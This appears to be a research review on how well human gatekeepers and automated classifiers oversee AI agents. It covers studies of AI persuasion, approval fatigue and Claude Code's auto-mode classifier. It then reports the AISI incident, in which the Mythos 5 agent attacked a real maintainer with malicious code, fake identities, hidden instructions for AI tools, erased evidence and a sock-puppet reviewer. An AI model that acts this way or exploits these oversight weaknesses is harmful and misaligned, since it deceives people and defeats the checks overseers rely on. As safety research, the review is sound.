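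It also follows that organisations must test every check they rely on. This conclusion assumes the least, only that a gatekeeper might fail and that nobody can tell by asking them. Tarwedge's estimate that he had a 0% chance of losing illustrates the second point. Ditz and colleagues add a reason from computer security. Human oversight is part of a system's defences, so attackers may target it, and an organisation that doesn't secure its oversight may even increase the risk by giving them another way in.

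An organisation could test its approvers by mixing harmless imitations of dangerous requests with real requests and counting how many of the imitations they approve. The test would have to be large, because a user who would wrongly approve 3% of such requests still has about a 5% chance of refusing 100 in a row. To be 95% confident that the rate is below 1%, the organisation would need about 300 consecutive refusals. It could collect those from an agent's users within weeks, but a board that makes four major release decisions a year would need 75 years, even if every decision were a test. Directors can rehearse with invented cases instead, but like the gatekeepers in the box game, they would know that their answers had no real consequences.

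## How well current AI persuades people who must decide

Researchers have measured AI persuasion on volunteers, who rated political proposals, answered quizzes or made pretend business decisions. These experiments show fairly well how persuasive current systems are in a short text conversation, but they show less clearly how persuasive the systems would be to someone whose job is to refuse. No published experiment seems to have had an AI system argue with working safety reviewers, directors or regulators and counted how many gave in.

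### AI against expert persuaders

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) is the largest comparison of AI and human persuaders, with four experiments covering 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three, volunteers rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with a persuader for about 14 minutes, and then rated their agreement again. The researchers did not tell them whether the persuader was a person or an AI model. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

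The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. The debaters chose the proposals they expected to argue best, spent about eight paid hours researching them, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The AI still beat them and every other group.

| Human persuaders | Shift in opinion compared with the control group | AI's lead over them |
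|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |

A gatekeeper has to say yes or no, so the number of people who changed sides matters more. Among volunteers who initially opposed the proposal, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34%, depending on the group, after talking to a person.

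In the fourth experiment, each volunteer received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children. Compared with the control group, canvassers from a firm that had raised funds for the charity increased the average gift by 6.6 pence, while Claude Opus 4.6 increased it by 21.3 pence. Donations are better evidence than reported opinions, but the sum was tiny, the cause was good and nobody had a duty to refuse.

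The effects mostly faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted volunteers from the first three experiments again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero. This fading doesn't help a user who approves a command on the spot. It could help a director who can postpone a decision, but the follow-up does not show how much of the effect disappears in a week.

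### Limiting speed and length

Hackenburg and colleagues also tried to close the gap between the AI and the debaters, first by coaching the debaters. Over two four-hour sessions, 43 of them practised against the AI and looked up what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. Their persuasive effect rose by only one point, which could easily be chance, and the AI still led by 4.1 points.

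The researchers then limited the AI to a debater's pace, cutting its usual message from 294 words to about 55 and slowing its replies from under a second to about 92 seconds. Its lead over the coached debaters disappeared, with an estimated difference of 0.0 points (95% confidence interval from −1.7 to 1.6).

The likely explanation is how much information the AI could fit into a conversation. The restriction cut its factual claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in how much each group persuaded people, though this is only a correlation. The claims did not have to be true, and the number of accurate claims predicted persuasion less well than the total number. Volunteers were also very bad at noticing falsehoods, since whether they thought their partner had lied was almost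 unrelated to the share of claims that were inaccurate.

An organisation could apply this result by, for example, requiring an agent to justify any unusual request in 50 words or making it wait before answering an objection. But the restricted AI was still about as persuasive as coached elite debaters, who moved opinion by 9.7 points. The experiment also changed speed and length together, so it can't show which one mattered. A delay between messages would do little to protect someone reading a long safety report at their own pace.

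Short messages also leave out information a reviewer may need. Volunteers who talked to the restricted AI rated how much they had learned roughly 12 points lower. A word limit is therefore better suited to a request to read a folder than to a case for releasing a model. For a release case, it might be better to limit the number of claims to what the reviewer has time to check.

### Decisions with a right answer

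A change of opinion about a policy is not necessarily a mistake. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2026) instead used questions with correct answers. They paid 888 people to answer ten two-choice questions correctly. Some worked alone, and the rest exchanged messages with either a paid human persuader or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024. For each question, the researchers randomly assigned the persuader to argue for the right or the wrong answer. The quiz takers knew their partner might be an AI and might not be helpful.

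Participants chose the answer Claude argued for 67.5% of the time, compared with 59.9% for human persuaders. When the persuader argued for the wrong answer, participants chose it 45.7% of the time with Claude and 35.4% with humans. Some would have chosen the wrong answer anyway, since people working alone got about 30% of the questions wrong. Those Claude tried to mislead got about 45% wrong, so its deception added about 15 wrong answers per 100 questions, roughly twice as many as the human persuaders' deception did.

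The advantage over humans depended on the model and on whether it argued for the correct answer. In a second experiment, DeepSeek v3 did no better than humans when it argued for correct answers, but it did better when it argued for wrong ones, with 34.7% of quiz takers following it compared with 28.2% for humans. This comparison is weaker because the human results came from the first experiment. There was also little room to improve on truthful humans, whom quiz takers already followed about 90% of the time.

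The experiment by Wachowiak and colleagues had no comparison group of people deciding alone, so the hidden-goal AI's 65.4% success rate includes an unknown share of choices that participants would have made anyway. Still, its file-access scenario is closer to a gatekeeper's real work than anything else in these studies. A coding agent helping the participant set up a website asked a series of yes-or-no questions, each nudging them towards giving it access to their whole home directory. A person who has agreed to several reasonable steps may not notice that the last one is different.

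Wachowiak and colleagues also tested whether the AI was more persuasive when it had the participant's personality scores and answers to questions about programming, chatbots and investing. This information made no significant difference. With only 120 participants, the study could have missed a moderate effect, and an AI would learn much less about someone from a short questionnaire than from months of working together. Still, the result doesn't support the fear that an AI will find the perfect argument for each researcher.

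### Learning to distrust a bad adviser

Most gatekeepers deal with the same system repeatedly, so they may learn when to doubt it. Liu and colleagues found some sign of this. On the first quiz question, people followed Claude about 13 percentage points more often than they followed human persuaders, but how often they followed Claude fell by about one point with each further question. The decline came from questions on which Claude argued for the wrong answer. After quiz takers had stayed confident in a correct answer while Claude argued against it, they followed Claude 60.5% of the time, down from 72.6%. There was no such drop for human persuaders.

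Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested whether this learning requires feedback. Participants discussed reasoning questions with an adviser that was always right, always wrong or right half the time. When participants saw the correct answer after each conversation, they followed the always-right adviser 67% of the time and the always-wrong one 21%. Without that feedback, they followed the always-right adviser 38% of the time and the always-wrong one 48%.

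The two studies' results are consistent if people learn only from errors they can see. Liu and colleagues' quiz takers got 70% of the answers right on their own and could often tell when Claude was wrong. In Jones and colleagues' first experiment, participants got 49% right before any advice, about as many as they would have by guessing.

Feedback did not fully protect participants. The first experiment ended with a question on which the participant had little confidence. The always-wrong adviser still persuaded participants 61% of the time, although they had just seen it give four wrong answers in a row. They knew it was unreliable but could not tell whether it was making honest mistakes or following instructions to mislead them. Overseers could easily make the same error and report a system's deliberate misdirection as a bug.

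A programmer gets quick feedback when a bad change breaks a test, but someone who lets an agent send a password to a stranger may not find out that it was a mistake until months later, if ever. An organisation that plants imitation requests to measure its approvers could also tell them afterwards which ones they got wrong, giving them some of the feedback that ordinary work lacks.

### Warnings and training

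Another approach is to warn people during the conversation. In Wachowiak and colleagues' study, the warden's private warnings more than halved the hidden-goal AI's success. They reduced it by 45 percentage points in the investment decision, 39 in file access and 38 in a choice of business strategy, but by only 19 in hiring, a reduction that could be due to chance.

The warden was a weaker model than the AI it was watching. This is encouraging because overseers may one day have to rely on trusted but less capable systems to check stronger ones. To test this further, the researchers ran 16,212 conversations in which AI models also played the target, the person making the decision. The persuader succeeded in 34.7% of cases without a warden, 13.5% with a warden no more capable than the target, and 10.8% with one as capable as the persuader. In a smaller set of conversations, the persuader's success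 rate was 23 percentage points lower when the warden explained its concern than when it could only send a fixed risk warning.

In two of the simulated scenarios, the gatekeeper oversees AI. In one, a confined AI asks its safety operator for unrestricted internet access. In the other, a lead researcher presses a safety reviewer to approve a model with three unresolved problems. But AI models played the operator and the reviewer, and when Wachowiak and colleagues compared simulated targets with real people, the models followed the warden's advice much more closely than the people did. The simulations are useful for comparing wardens, but they can't show how often a human reviewer would give in.

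Fan, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Train Yourself as an LLM*, tried training people before exposing them to a persuasive AI. About half of the 274 participants watched a video on the history of AI. The others spent about 15 minutes on LLMimic, an interactive tutorial in which they played a language model in training. They predicted the next word, imitated sample answers and picked responses people would prefer. Some of the examples showed how a model can learn to persuade or manipulate. Everyone then met an AI that asked for a charitable donation, tried to get money for no stated reason, or recommended a hotel.

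The tutorial lowered the odds of being persuaded by 42%. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so the fall in the chance itself is smaller. When asked for money without a reason, 32.4% of the people who had watched the video agreed to pay. If the average effect applied to this request, the tutorial would cut that to about 22%. The evidence is fairly thin, since the 95% confidence interval for the reduction in odds runs from 4% to 65%. The participants also knew they would not lose real money.

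Fan and colleagues could not explain how the tutorial worked. It raised people's scores on a questionnaire about understanding AI, but those scores did not predict who resisted. It also made people less likely to accept the charity's request and the hotel recommendation, so it may have taught general reluctance more than judgement. That would matter less for a guard who should nearly always refuse than for a reviewer who has to approve most of what they see. Nobody has tested whether the effect lasts beyond the session.

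### From volunteers to gatekeepers

Whether persuasion changes a decision depends heavily on where the person starts. Suppose an AI moves everyone by 13 points on a scale of willingness to approve, and people approve when they pass 50. A guard who starts at 5 ends at 18 and still refuses, while a director who starts at 45 ends at 58 and approves. Real shifts vary around the average, so a few guards might move much further. Still, persuasion is probably most dangerous in close decisions. Jones and colleagues found that advisers succeeded less often when people had been confident in their first answer.

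A duty to refuse should make people less inclined to agree at the outset, and none of the volunteers had one. Quiz takers who believed a lie lost only part of a small bonus, while a reviewer might lose a career. Most volunteers had at most a general warning that their partner might be wrong, whereas a trained guard would know which requests to distrust. These differences suggest that real gatekeepers would resist better. However, the conversations in these studies lasted only minutes, and the volunteers did not have managers waiting for them to approve a request.

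Some newer studies are more realistic in some respects. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) added real-world stakes to experiments on public policy, finance and health in the United States, Britain and India. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), 113 people used permission controls for an AI assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. The task resembles real oversight, but the study excluded software industry workers, and the assistant could not act on a real account. *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need* (2026) added human approval steps to AI-assisted social science, with the lead researcher as gatekeeper. By its own account, its results are not a "direct behavioural measurement of human gatekeepers", because it did not record how long they spent on each approval or what they looked at.

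Evidence about people doing their actual jobs is even scarcer. It includes a study of consultants who questioned an AI system's work and a British government test during which an open-source maintainer refused an AI's malicious code.

A proper experiment would recruit people who already do the job and give them written rules about what to refuse. Harmful requests would be rare and would arrive among ordinary work over several weeks. The experiment would need to penalize wrong refusals as well as wrong approvals, because a reviewer who loses nothing by refusing can refuse everything. Participants could consult colleagues as usual, and a sandbox would keep any wrong approval from doing harm.

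The experiment would also need a comparison group that received the same harmful requests with an accurate description and no argument. Otherwise, researchers couldn't tell people the AI persuaded from people who weren't paying attention. They should also warn some participants in each group that the system may be trying to manipulate them, to see how much a warning helps.

The numbers are demanding. Suppose reviewers wrongly approve 1% of harmful requests that come without an argument and 3% of those that an AI argues for. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% significance level, the number of harmful requests needed in each group is:

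n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.01 × 0.99 + 0.03 × 0.97) / 0.02² ≈ 765

With 50 reviewers in each group, each reviewer would need to see about 15 harmful requests, which means about 300 requests in total if one in 20 were harmful. They would need to see more if the same people kept making the same mistakes. A company could collect that many decisions from users of a coding agent fairly quickly. Safety reviewers who spend weeks on a single model could not make that many decisions, so a study of their work would have to use shorter exercises or look for much larger effects.

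## Approving an agent's actions one at a time

Users of AI agents are the easiest gatekeepers to study because they make so many approval decisions. Several experiments in 2026 measured how often these users approve actions they should refuse.

### How an approval prompt works

An agent acts by producing a tool call, a request that names an operation (a tool) and fills in the details, such as the recipient and text of an email. Before running the call, the software around the agent can ask the user to allow or deny it. If the user allows the call, the software runs it and gives the agent the result. If the user denies it, the agent may stop or try something else.

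Rules can determine which actions need a prompt. "Allow" rules let matching actions run without one, "never" rules block them, and "ask" rules send them to the user. Users often create an "allow" rule by clicking a button such as "always allow" in the prompt. An automated reviewer, usually a second language model, can also decide whether an action runs.

Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, examined five commercial agents from Anthropic and OpenAI. They found that users often had to choose between frequent prompts and an automated reviewer that gave them little information or control. ChatGPT's chat mode required approval for every action that had a permission setting, and they found no way to grant it in advance. In agent mode, which operates a remote browser, they could not set any permissions for the browser.

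### What a 93% approval rate shows

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, accept 93% of permission prompts. A later company post, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), puts the figure at 97%. Both posts present the high rate as a sign that people have stopped paying attention.

The rate alone proves little. Suppose a user receives 1,000 requests, of which 10 are harmful, and refuses 70. A careful user might refuse all 10 harmful requests, along with 60 harmless ones that they would rather handle differently. A user who refuses at random will catch, on average:

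10 × 0.07 = 0.7 harmful requests

This second user has about a 48% chance of approving all 10. Both users approve 93% of requests. A perfect reviewer would approve 99%, so a good reviewer will have a very high approval rate when nearly every request is harmless.

It is more useful to measure approval of harmful and harmless requests separately. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, asked 80 volunteers to make 12 decisions each, half of them about unsafe requests. Those who saw a conventional prompt, with a short description of the action, approved 91.7% of the safe requests and 55.0% of the unsafe ones. If only 1% of requests were unsafe, people with these error rates would approve:

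0.99 × 91.7% + 0.01 × 55.0% ≈ 91.3%

Anyone who saw only that total might take them for careful reviewers, although they miss more than half of the unsafe requests.

Anthropic has better evidence of inattention than its overall approval rates. It hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. They worked in an environment built for the study, so they had no files of their own to lose, and some may have assumed that nothing there could do real damage. People protecting their own work would probably do better, though nobody knows by how much. Anthropic also published the result to justify replacing prompts with its own automated reviewer.

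Anthropic adds that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code proposes but only 3% of its requests to act, and infers that they review plans more carefully. They may, but someone can also reject a plan because they prefer a different design, so the gap doesn't measure attention alone.

### Fatigue and missing information

About 17% of testers who saw the dangerous command early in a session refused it, compared with about 5% of those who had already seen 50 or more prompts. Approval fatigue could explain this difference, but each tester saw only one such command, so the comparison is between different people. Those who got through 50 prompts may have been quicker to click from the start. Fatigue also can't be the whole explanation, because about 83% of testers approved the command even early in a session.

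Users differ in how carefully they say they read permission requests. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered questions about permissions. Of those 107, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time, and Salerno and colleagues think the true share is probably higher. About three-quarters said they look harder at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges. That would be a sensible way to ration attention if people do it, but the survey recorded only what they said.

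Many users get rid of the prompts. Anthropic found that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks turned off. By June 2026, nearly half of the active users of its command-line version had written rules that let some shell commands run without asking, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), 13 of 16 people said they used "always allow" just to dismiss prompts. The rule stays in force, so a click meant to clear one harmless request can approve a dangerous one later. The paper proposes limiting each "always allow" to a narrow boundary, so that each click approves much less.

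*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports about agents and users' files and traced 105 of them partly to problems with user review. Automatic approval played a part in 80 reports and uninformative prompts in 31. The reports are not a random sample, but they suggest that missing prompts may do more damage than prompts people misunderstand.

A careful reader can still miss a harmful action if the approval prompt leaves out important information. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most approval prompts in products show only a command on a single line. In an example from Hossain and colleagues, a user asks an agent to send an auditor only the summary totals from some invoices. The agent copies the raw invoice rows into a file and, several steps later, asks to send that file to the auditor. The user has approved the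 recipient and the file name looks ordinary, so even a careful reader of the prompt has no reason to refuse.

Hossain and colleagues compared four versions of the prompt:

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
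| Those details, the user's original instructions and a log of every step | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged to show the action's overall effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Participants made only 12 decisions in about 20 minutes, so fatigue probably explains little of the 55%. Most of the improvement came from giving them more facts, and the further gain from arranging those facts could be due to chance. Even with the best prompt, participants approved about a quarter of the unsafe requests and took twice as long as with the short description. Reviewing 100 requests would take 55 minutes instead of 27, so better prompts are practical only if there are fewer requests to review.

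### Yan's experiment with standing rules

One way to reduce the number of prompts is to let users decide in advance which actions to allow. Ting Yan tested this in August 2026 in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* The 113 participants supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and errands. The tasks required 11 of the assistant's 18 actions. The other seven were overreach, meaning they went beyond what the user had asked for. For example, the assistant offered to buy $12 travel insurance, to read recent bank transactions and to permanently delete an old timesheet.

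Yan compared three designs. In the first, 34 people approved or denied every action. In the second, a language model reviewed the actions beforehand, allowed eight and sent the other 10 to each of 44 participants. In the third, 35 people began by setting a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and accessing private information. Five required actions fell outside these categories and ran automatically.

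| | Case-by-case approval | Automated reviewer | Standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Overreach prompts that users approved | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Time spent, including writing rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

After statistical adjustment, standing rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than case-by-case approval (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). They also blocked 14.5 points less than the automated reviewer, but that difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

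The rules were weak because most of them left the decision to a later prompt. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. Of the 148 overreach actions that went ahead under this design, participants had approved 133 at a prompt, and only 15 ran automatically. A "never" rule is a small precommitment, and few people were willing to make it. Both actions involving private information were overreach, so "never" would have blocked only overreach in that category, but 23 of the 35 participants chose "ask". They couldn't have known this when they wrote the rules, so choosing "ask" was reasonable.

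People with standing rules approved two-thirds of the overreach they saw at prompts, compared with about two-fifths under case-by-case approval, and this is harder to explain. Some of the people most likely to refuse had chosen "never" and so saw fewer prompts, which raises the approval rate among the prompts that remained. But this can't explain the overall result, because the 39.6% includes everything the "never" rules blocked. Writing rules may have made people feel that they had already done the careful thinking. The experiment can't show whether it did, though participants reported a strong sense of control under all three designs.

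Yan extended recruitment for the standing-rules group alone, so its later members were not randomly assigned. Leaving them out reduces that group to 16 people and gives a similar gap from case-by-case approval, 25.0 points. A more serious limitation is that overreach is sometimes welcome. Under case-by-case approval, 88% of participants let the assistant call the airport to confirm their flight, which many people would appreciate. Excluding that action lowers the share of overreach they approved from 40% to 32%.

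Still, some participants went against their own stated wishes. Before the task, Yan asked everyone how they would want an assistant to handle similar situations. In 56 cases, someone with standing rules had answered "never" to a matching question but later chose an "ask" rule and got a prompt about the action. They approved the action in 24 of those cases.

### Oversight and the loss of skill

Computer security researchers encountered much of this problem before AI agents existed. Salerno and colleagues recount research on browser warnings and security dialogues showing that people's responses depend on how a warning looks, and that people pay less attention to a warning after seeing it repeatedly, an effect psychologists call habituation. Hossain and colleagues cite findings that few people read or understood the permission screens shown when they installed an app, and that people tended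 to accept consent dialogues that looked like familiar boilerplate. Some warning designs worked much better than others, so the research does not show that warnings are useless.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that "oversight degrades the overseer". To oversee an agent well, a person needs sustained attention, an understanding of what the agent is doing and enough skill to recognise a mistake. People used to maintain these abilities by doing the work that the agent now does. The better the agent gets, the less often the person has to intervene, and the less prepared they are when it fails. Lisanne Bainbridge described this "irony of automation" in 1983.

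Mitchell and colleagues add that training could make the problem worse. If developers treat approvals as a sign of success and tired users approve anything fluent, training could reward confident, oversimplified summaries, which would make later users even less careful. They present this as a possibility and do not report a case of it.

One objection is that people will adapt to agents, as they learned to judge search results. Mitchell and colleagues reply that people evaluate search results but have to authorise an agent's actions as they happen. They answer a second objection, that better explanations will solve the problem, by arguing that people need attention and judgement to use an explanation and may trust a bad one.

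The argument combines a loss of attention during a session, which a break might restore, with a loss of skill over months or years. Anthropic's testers provide some evidence for the first. For the second, Mitchell and colleagues rely mainly on evidence from other kinds of work, including essay writing, and on developers' accounts of their own experience. Nobody seems to have followed agent users for months to see whether they got worse at recognising dangerous commands. Many users also never had the skill, and breaks or practice won't determine whether someone who has never written a program understands a shell command.

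Mitchell and colleagues suggest enforced breaks, rotating people between tasks, regular practice without AI, and planting known errors to see whether overseers catch them. They also suggest letting users review related changes in a batch, which is closer to reviewing finished work. An employer could adopt these measures, although closely monitoring approvals is also a form of workplace surveillance. Someone using an agent alone at home can't share the reviewing with other people.

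### Approval without persuasion

All of these experiments produced wrong approvals without a persuasive AI, so the AI-box argument isn't needed to explain the results. Anthropic changed only the command that its testers saw. Yan's prompts described each action without recommending it, and if a participant refused, the assistant skipped the action and moved on. Some people weren't paying attention, some lacked the facts, and some were probably happy for the assistant to do a little extra.

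Persuasion could make little difference to how often people approve dangerous commands. Anthropic's testers approved 86.4% of them, so an agent whose arguments always worked could have raised the rate by only 13.6 percentage points.

An agent has more opportunity to persuade users who read and understand their prompts. Under case-by-case approval, Yan's participants refused about 60% of the overreach, and an agent able to argue might have changed some of those decisions. It might try a series of leading questions, like those Wachowiak and colleagues' coding agent asked about file access. Better prompts could therefore reduce the total number of failures while increasing the share caused by persuasion.

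### Automated review as a replacement

An obvious remedy for inattention is a reviewer that doesn't tire, such as Claude Code's auto mode. It lets the agent read files and edit those inside the user's project without a check, because these actions either change nothing or are easy to review later. Most other actions go to a classifier, a language model that judges whether an action is dangerous and whether the user authorised it. A fast first pass flags suspicious actions, and a slower second pass reasons about those. If the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the decision returns to the user.

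Anthropic made auto mode the default for individual and team subscribers in August 2026. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), later versions start in this mode on every plan.

An agent might talk an automated reviewer into a bad decision. Anthropic therefore hides the agent's messages and tool results from the classifier that reviews its actions. The classifier sees only what the user wrote and the action the agent is trying to take. In Anthropic's tests, it did worse when it could also read the agent's messages and tool results. Without them, though, it sometimes can't tell whether the agent looked up a detail, such as the name of a job to cancel, or made it up.

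The classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands shown to the 1,053 testers. It did slightly worse on 52 real cases in which Claude Code had gone beyond what an employee wanted, missing 17% of them. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. The classifier also wrongly blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions. If these rates held for the earlier example of 1,000 requests with 10 harmful ones, it would catch about eight of the 10 and block about four harmless requests. The user who refuses at random would catch fewer than one harmful request and block 69 harmless ones.

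In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the action as dangerous but wrongly classed it as authorised by the user. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up" some proposed changes has not necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

Adding a human to the classifier would have helped very little in the tester study. The classifier missed 116 commands, and the testers refused only six of those, so using both checks would have raised the share blocked from 89.0% to 89.6%. If the testers' errors had been independent of the classifier's, they would have caught about 16 of the 116. The testers and the classifier apparently tended to miss the same commands.

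The effect of a reviewer also depends on whether it can block the actions it flags. Yan's automated reviewer flagged all seven overreach actions, but it could only pass them to the participants, who approved 46% of them. Blocking everything it flagged would have stopped all the overreach, but it would also have stopped three of the 11 required actions, including the airport ride the user had asked for.

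Evidence from real use is weaker. Among Claude Code sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm the user had not asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. A model graded the harm, and because users chose their own mode, the two groups may have been doing different work. Apollo Research, an outside AI safety company, also found weaknesses when it attacked the classifier with deliberately difficult cases. The classifier's miss rate fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic strengthened it.

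Like people, automated reviewers can also lack information. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Shall We Approve?* that the same command to clear old build files can be harmless in one project and delete the source code in another, depending on a file the command uses. Most automated reviewers judge the text of the request, so they can't tell these cases apart. Wu and colleagues' system first runs the command in an isolated copy, then judges what the command did. It allowed less harm than the six existing systems they tested, though they designed one of the two benchmarks themselves.

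Replacing millions of distracted users with one classifier also means that any blind spot in the classifier affects all of them at once. Users will also get less practice, so when the system falls back to asking the user after three blocks, the prompt will reach someone who rarely sees one. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems (the ones customers depend on) themselves. That is good advice if such changes are rare and the reviewer has time to investigate each one. A person who makes three of these decisions a week has a much better chance of noticing a dangerous command than a tester who has just clicked through 50 prompts.

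## Safety reviewers and code reviewers

People who review finished work have to decide whether something that looks complete has anything wrong with it. Most of the evidence on how well they do this comes from experiments. In the one real case, an AI agent, Mythos 5, spent about 34 hours trying to get a stranger who maintained an open-source project to accept malicious code.

### The Mythos 5 case

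The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. In late July 2026, it was testing whether agents could find a protected piece of data on a simulated network. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, it ran this test 122 times, with seven models, under deliberately permissive conditions. The agents could use the open internet, and AISI had switched off the filters that developers use to block cyberattacks. The public cannot use the models in this form.

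One agent, running on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, searched the internet for anything connected to the exercise. According to The Hacker News, a cybersecurity news site, the name of a real open-source project matched a keyword from the exercise, and the agent took the project to be part of the test. It planned to get malicious code into the project and wait for an automatic update to carry it onto a machine in the simulated network. The project was unrelated to the exercise, so the plan could not have worked. But if the maintainer (the person who decides which changes go into a project) had accepted the code, it would have compromised the project's developers and anyone who later downloaded the software.

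The agent researched the maintainer and proposed a change on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The change hid the malicious code alongside a working bug fix. The agent also wrote to the maintainer and a second developer under invented names, and left hidden instructions for the AI tools that some programmers use to sort bug reports.

A member of the public came across one of the agent's scripts, found it suspicious and ran it in an isolated environment. The agent briefly gained access to that environment, but the person then warned publicly that the proposed change contained malware.

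The agent denied this and rewrote the history of its change to remove the evidence. It then used a second account, posing as a user of the software, to say that it had reviewed the code and found nothing wrong. According to a summary of the model's reasoning in AISI's technical report, reproduced by the programmer and blogger Simon Willison (2026), the agent planned to post this second comment a few minutes after its own denial so that it would read as independent feedback. The first account then thanked the second for "the independent verification". The agent tried three versions of the malicious code, replacing each one after someone objected to it. The maintainer closed the request without accepting any of them.

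AISI discovered the incident on 28 July, when its security team noticed unusual traffic leaving a test machine, and it stopped every run within an hour. It later counted 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of the 122 runs, 17 of them by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It found no resulting harm. As Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) notes, Mythos 5 went beyond the exercise in nine of its 43 runs, so the behaviour was not limited to a single run, although one agent was responsible for most of it.

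### Why the maintainer refused

The maintainer made the right decision, but it is hard to tell whether they would have done so without help. A stranger had already said publicly that the code was malicious, and GitHub had held back the project's automatic checks as a precaution with a first-time contributor. AISI says that the margin was "narrow" in several cases.

The agent also made itself easier to catch by spreading the malware beyond the proposed change. The bystander found the malware because of these extra attempts, and the resulting warning defeated the first one. An agent that made fewer attempts might have got further.

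A maintainer can find malware hidden in a bug fix by reading the code closely, but that would not have exposed the fake second reviewer. A second opinion is useful only if it comes from a different person, and on a public website a maintainer often cannot tell whether it does.

### A reason to try

Generalising from the box to all human oversight assumes that an AI system has some reason to try to persuade its gatekeepers. This case suggests that trying to finish a task can be reason enough. Nobody told the agent to deceive anyone. AISI thinks the agent kept looking for ways to complete the exercise, and deceiving people was one of the ways it found. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions made the exercise look impossible by legitimate means. This can't fully explain the behaviour, because agents sometimes broke out of the exercise even when they had everything they needed to solve it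 legitimately.

AISI had not told the agents to leave real people alone because earlier models had not seemed to need the instruction. Willison thought attacks on real targets were "entirely unsurprising" given open internet access and no filters, which is a fair criticism of the test. Those conditions explain how the agent could reach a real maintainer, but they don't explain as well why it invented a reviewer after someone had caught it.

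In August, AISI could not tell whether the agent had believed that the maintainer was part of the simulation. The agent had ruled out one attack because it might do real harm, and shortly before submitting the malicious change it had concluded that GitHub was probably real. But at other points it reasoned that everything was simulated.

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, October 2026) reported experiments for AISI that recreated the situation in a simulation. Mythos 5 frequently concluded, for invalid reasons, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when the researchers asked it directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. According to The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*, the researchers repeatedly edited the model's summary of events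 to state that the target was a real person unrelated to the test, but the attack rate did not fall.

Anthropic ran its own experiments by restarting the original run from a particular point. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of these replays, compared with 0% to 13% for three other models. The tendency therefore varies widely between models, though Järviniemi and colleagues found similar problems in models from other companies.

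### XZ Utils

A human attacker, or a group of them, had already got much further with the same kind of pressure. XZ Utils is a set of compression tools that most versions of Linux include. In 2021, someone using the name Jia Tan began sending useful changes to its unpaid maintainer, Lasse Collin. In 2022, several other accounts complained on the project's mailing list that Collin was too slow and should bring in another maintainer. Collin replied that he had long-term mental health problems and that the project was a hobby. He gave Jia Tan more and more responsibility, and by March 2023 Jia Tan was publishing new versions.

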